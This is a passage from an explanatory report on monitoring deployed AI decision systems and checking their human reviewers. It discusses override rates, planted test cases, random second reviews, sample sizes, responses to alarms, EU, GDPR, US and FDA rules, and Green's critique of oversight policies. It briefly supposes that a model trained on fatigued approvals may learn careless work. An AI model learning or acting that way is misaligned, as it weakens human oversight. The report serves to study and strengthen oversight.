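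| Complaints | Problems nobody thought to measure | Errors that people don't notice or can't contest |

Checking inputs and outputs is the earliest way to detect errors because the organisation has both as soon as the system runs. In Allegheny County, a database fault put false zeros into the inputs to its child welfare scores. Staff could have detected the fault by comparing the share of zeros in each input with the share in the training data, without waiting to learn what happened to any child.

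A change in inputs is a reason to check a model, but it doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate. If the share of claimants with irregular pay rises from 10% to 30%, Dana's agency should check whether false positives have increased, but they may not have. A model can also become less accurate while its inputs look the same, which is harder to notice. For example, if fraudsters learn to invent steady jobs, the model will miss more fraud even though the inputs look as ordinary as before.

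Outcomes are the closest measure of error, but they can take months to arrive and are incomplete because of selective labels. To check for bias, an organisation also needs to know which group each person belongs to. DWP lacked this information for most protected characteristics when it tested its advances model.

Complaints can reveal causes of error that no statistic was designed to detect, such as the journeys through Ireland that made HMRC claimants appear to have emigrated. Asking users for feedback can be unreliable. Rao and colleagues describe workshops in which one participant warned that people ignore automated surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

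### Checking the reviewers

The override rate is easy to collect but also easy to misread, because it doesn't include the errors reviewers miss. Suppose two agencies each process 1,000 outputs a month, and reviewers at both override 20, a rate of 2%. At the first agency, the system made 20 errors and the reviewers corrected them all. At the second, it made 120 errors, and the reviewers corrected 20 and missed 100.

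A low override rate is especially hard to interpret when people approve many routine actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve. If a developer then trains the next model on those approvals, the model may learn that careless work is acceptable. Setting a target of 5% overrides would not solve the problem, because staff could meet it by overturning correct outputs.

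Planted test cases measure reviewers' attention more directly. The deployer mixes files with known answers into the normal queue, some with correct AI outputs and some with wrong ones. It then counts how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. Airport screening software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. The result is useful only if the planted errors resemble real ones and reviewers can't recognise the test files. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. The deployer has to cancel any decision on a test file before it triggers a letter or a payment.

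In a random second review, another person decides a sample of real cases again without seeing the system's output or the first decision. If reviewers checked 200 random cases at each of the two agencies above, they would find about 20 remaining errors at the second agency and none at the first. The sample should include cases that the system decided without a reviewer, since nobody else checks those.

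When the two reviewers disagree, someone has to determine who was wrong using better evidence, such as payslips or a biopsy. If both reviewers think irregular pay looks suspicious, they will agree on the same wrong answer. Planted cases avoid this problem because the deployer knows the right answer, but they test only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

### How long it takes to notice a change

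Monitoring can be slow when the affected group is small. Suppose an agency wants to know whether its error rate for one group has risen from 5% to 10%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate has doubled. The number of checked cases it needs is about

*n* = [1.645√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)²,

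where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the old error rate and *p*<sub>1</sub> the new one. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of noticing a real change. With error rates of 5% and 10%, *n* is about 150. Among 150 checked cases, the agency would expect seven or eight errors at the old rate and 15 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at about 12.

If the group makes up 5% of all cases and a fifth of its cases get an outcome label, one decision in 100 adds a labeled case from the group. To collect 150 labeled cases, the agency has to make 15,000 decisions, which takes 15 months at 1,000 a month. In that time it decides 750 cases from the group and gets about 75 wrong, compared with about 38 at the old error rate.

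| Error rate rises from 5% to | Checked cases needed | Total decisions | Time at 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 820 | 82,000 | Nearly 7 years |
| 10% | 150 | 15,000 | 15 months |
| 15% | 45 | 4,500 | 4–5 months |

The agency can shorten the wait by choosing which cases to check. It decides about 50 cases a month from this group, so carefully re-examining all of them would give it the 150 it needs in three months. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching the effort to the risk, which here would mean checking more of the cases where a wrong decision does the most harm.

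These figures are optimistic. They assume that the agency already knows the old error rate. If it has to estimate that rate too, it needs about 340 checked cases from before the change and 340 from after it. The labelled cases also have to be typical of the group, which selective labels often prevent. And an agency that monitors ten groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Repeating the tests every month raises that chance further. Some statistical methods account for repeated testing, but they generally need more data to detect the same change.

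### What happens after an alarm

Someone first has to find out whether the alarm is real, and whether the cause lies in the data, the model or the reviewers. Organisations don't always prepare for this step. A participant in one of the NIST workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

Changing the threshold is often the fastest response. If Dana's agency raised its threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, it would immediately stop flagging many honest claimants, but it would also let more fraud through. It would still flag an honest claimant whose irregular pay gives her a score of 0.95.

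Returning to an earlier version can also be quick, if the developer has kept it and it still works with the current data. This helps when an update caused the errors, but not with drift, because the older version was built for even older cases. Retraining can adapt a model to new cases, but it takes longer and needs labels more reliable than Dana's refusal.

Withdrawing a system stops its errors, but people then have to do its work. At 20 minutes a claim, 1,000 claims a month take 333 hours, the work of more than two full-time employees. An agency that has cut those jobs, or whose staff have never decided a claim without the system, may keep a faulty model running because it has no alternative.

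An update can introduce new errors even when it improves overall accuracy. Suppose the old model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. The new one corrects 30 of those errors but makes 20 new ones, for a total of 40. The developer can truthfully report 20% fewer errors, although 20 people who would have got a right output from the old model now get a wrong one. If most of them belong to one group, the update has also added bias.

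Reviewers may miss these new errors because they have learned where to distrust the old model. Experiments in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update could make the AI more accurate but people and AI together less accurate if it conflicted with what users had learned about when to trust the AI. A deployer can reduce this risk by running the new version in the background alongside the old one and examining the cases where their outputs differ. It can then tell reviewers what has changed before they start using the new version.

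None of these responses corrects past decisions. To reopen those, a deployer needs a record for each case of which model version ran, what data it received, what output and threshold it used, what the reviewer saw and decided, and who received the result. Suppose an agency discovers that its model misread irregular pay for six months and affected some of 6,000 claims. With complete records, it can run all 6,000 through a corrected model and might find that 400 are no longer flagged. If reviewers refused 150 of those 400, the agency can recheck the 150 first and then notify the housing office and anyone else who received the finding.

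If the agency has overwritten the old data or doesn't know which model version scored each claim, it has to recheck all 6,000 or wait for people to complain. Even complete records don't show which refusals were wrong. Some of the 150 people may have been ineligible for other reasons. A reviewer influenced by an earlier flag may also have made a mistake that the corrected model would repeat.

### What organisations do in practice

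Rao and colleagues based their NIST report, published in March 2026, on three workshops and 87 papers. Staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, which ran in April and May 2025. The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, such as whether the service stays available
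- human factors, meaning how people and the system interact
- security
- compliance with laws and standards
- large-scale impacts on people

The report lists more kinds of challenge under human factors, the category closest to automation bias, than under any other. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the material in the papers, which suggests that researchers have neglected a problem that practitioners notice. Workshop participants wanted better ways to record how people change their behaviour as they use a system, and thought that organisations paid too little attention to the feedback between people and AI. They also said that organisations often do not know who uses a system, even though a mistake may matter more if the user is a doctor or a child. Employers cannot see some of this use because staff use AI tools through personal accounts.

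The report collects experts' concerns, focusing on generative AI, and does not measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well. Participants also described reasons not to monitor, including cost, a lack of qualified staff and the risk of having to disclose embarrassing results. One said that getting approval for a field study could take months. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should combine data on where AI is used with data on incidents and effects. This would supply the usage figures that incident databases lack.

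Better figures are available for hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals in a 2024 national survey used predictive AI within their electronic health records, for instance to identify patients at high risk. The table shows what those that did said about evaluating their models.

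| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The share that checked all or most models for bias had risen from 44% in 2023. Very few hospitals seem to have said they evaluated none of their models. But the survey usually went to the chief information officer or whoever knew most about the hospital's IT, and about a fifth of them did not know whether anyone checked for bias. Nearly three-quarters of hospitals said several people or committees were responsible for evaluation, which can bring in more expertise or leave each group assuming that another is doing the work.

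These figures probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. Only 51% of hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to allow for this, but hospitals with poor monitoring may have been less willing to respond for reasons the weights cannot correct. A single test on 100 patients could also count as an evaluation, as monthly checks would. By the sample-size formula, a test that small would usually miss a doubling of errors in a group making up 5% of the patients.

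Hospitals that buy their models seem to check them less. According to ACDIS's *61% of hospitals using AI-systems do not evaluate models for bias*, which summarises a study of the 2023 survey, hospitals that had built their own tools were more likely to report local evaluation. (The headline confuses two of the study's results, which were that 61% of hospitals using such models checked them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias.) In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their health records. They are therefore in a similar position to the hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis model, whose performance varied greatly from site to site. The American Hospital Association (2026) survey form again includes questions about AI, so newer figures should follow.

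### The EU's rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies most of its monitoring duties to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, public benefits, policing and courts, listed in Annex III, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The act's term for the developer is "provider". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed several of the duties in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

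| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor use and keep logs | Same as article 14 |
| 72 | Developer | Collect and analyse performance data after release | 2 August 2026 on paper |
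| 73 | Developer | Report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in certain harmful decisions | 2 August 2026 on paper |

The last three dates are uncertain. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, does not list these articles among the exceptions to the act's general start date. But the articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. A developer could therefore argue that there is nothing to report on yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the rules for Annex III systems and does not mention the three articles separately. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, someone refused a benefit in 2026 cannot be sure that article 86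 applies.

Under article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to notice anomalies, interpret its outputs, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. For remote biometric identification, which includes some face searches, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police from this rule. Even where it applies, both people may mistake the same resemblance for a match.

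Article 26 requires deployers to give the people who oversee the system training, authority and support. If deployers find a serious risk, they must suspend use and inform the developer. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. But in the Australian and Dutch benefits cases, more than two and a half years passed between a clear warning and a halt. A deployer that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have the evidence needed to reopen most of the decisions.

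According to the law firm CMS, monitoring under article 72 must cover a system's performance throughout its life and, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template for developers' monitoring plans.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers normally have to report within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within ten days if someone has died and two days for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must then investigate and correct the problem. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause, which helps investigators but could delay an urgent repair. Reporting also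 depends on someone connecting the harm to the system, which seldom happens with missed diagnoses. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on these reports by August 2025 but issued only a draft for comment that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

Many older systems will be exempt from the high-risk rules. If a company sells a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the rules will apply to that tool only after a significant change in its design. Until then, the company can keep selling the same model to new customers. This gives developers a reason to avoid a major redesign, even one that would reduce bias. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

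The 2026 changes allow deployers, and developers of systems that are not high-risk, to use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. They must protect the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This removes a legal obstacle to comparing outcomes by group, but it doesn't require anyone to compare them, and it doesn't help if people decline to provide the information.

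### The right to a human decision or an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It generally protects people from decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

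The GDPR's restrictions on decisions based "solely" on automated processing do not cover most decisions that involve a human reviewer. Data protection authorities say that a token human signature is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a fraud score that nearly always led to a refusal, although each court would have to examine how much the staff relied on it.

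Article 86 of the AI Act has a wider reach because it covers decisions in which a person takes part, as the deployers' guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. An affected person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This could have helped Dutch parents, who had to answer suspicions without knowing that a model had selected them. The person still needs somewhere to challenge the decision, because an explanation does not correct it.

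### US rules for federal agencies and medical devices

The main US rule for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place, including testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. If a system does not meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it or get a waiver from its chief AI officer.

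This covers more of the correction process than a rule that only requires human oversight, because it connects monitoring to appeals and withdrawal. But each agency classifies its own systems and judges its own monitoring. It also applies only to federal agencies, so it would not bind Allegheny County, the Fargo police or a private health insurer.

Because updates to a medical device can introduce new errors, the FDA normally requires a new authorisation for a significant change. A 2022 law lets manufacturers instead ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. Under the agency's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks.

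For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a cancer detector on images from new scanners. The manufacturer could promise to release an update only if the software finds at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed set of test images and performs no worse for any of the listed patient groups. If an update passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. This makes correction faster and stops developers from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. But the plan is optional, and it can't cover a cause of error that nobody foresaw.

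### Ben Green's objection to human oversight rules

Many of these rules rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and that the policies can therefore make matters worse. An agency can justify a flawed system by promising that someone will check its outputs. If the system then causes harm, the reviewer can be blamed, although other officials chose the system and set the workload.

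The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) responded to concerns about bias in its advances model by saying that a person makes the final decision. That argument holds only if staff correct the model's bias, and the department's main evidence was refusals by those same staff.

Green opposes letting algorithms make agencies' decisions alone. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopts the system.

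One reply is that oversight fails because organisations design it badly. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm rather than by whether a person is present. They also divide the work among several people. This answers part of Green's objection, because no single reviewer has to notice a bias that appears only across thousands of cases. But they accept, citing Green, that people may be unable to oversee some systems at all.

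Mitchell and colleagues likewise want developers to add pauses at important points and deployers to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. They base these proposals on earlier research on automation, so a deployer would still have to measure whether they helped. The legal scholar Johann Laux goes further in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, where he assumes that overseers may be incompetent or biased and proposes checks on them such as limited terms, collective decisions and review by courts.

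Reviewers sometimes help, as Allegheny County's call workers and the judge in the Wisconsin trial did, so Green's claim is too strong if it means that they never do. But reviewers did badly in many of the other studies, which supports his demand for evidence about the particular system and its reviewers. Planted cases and random second reviews could provide that evidence, but article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.
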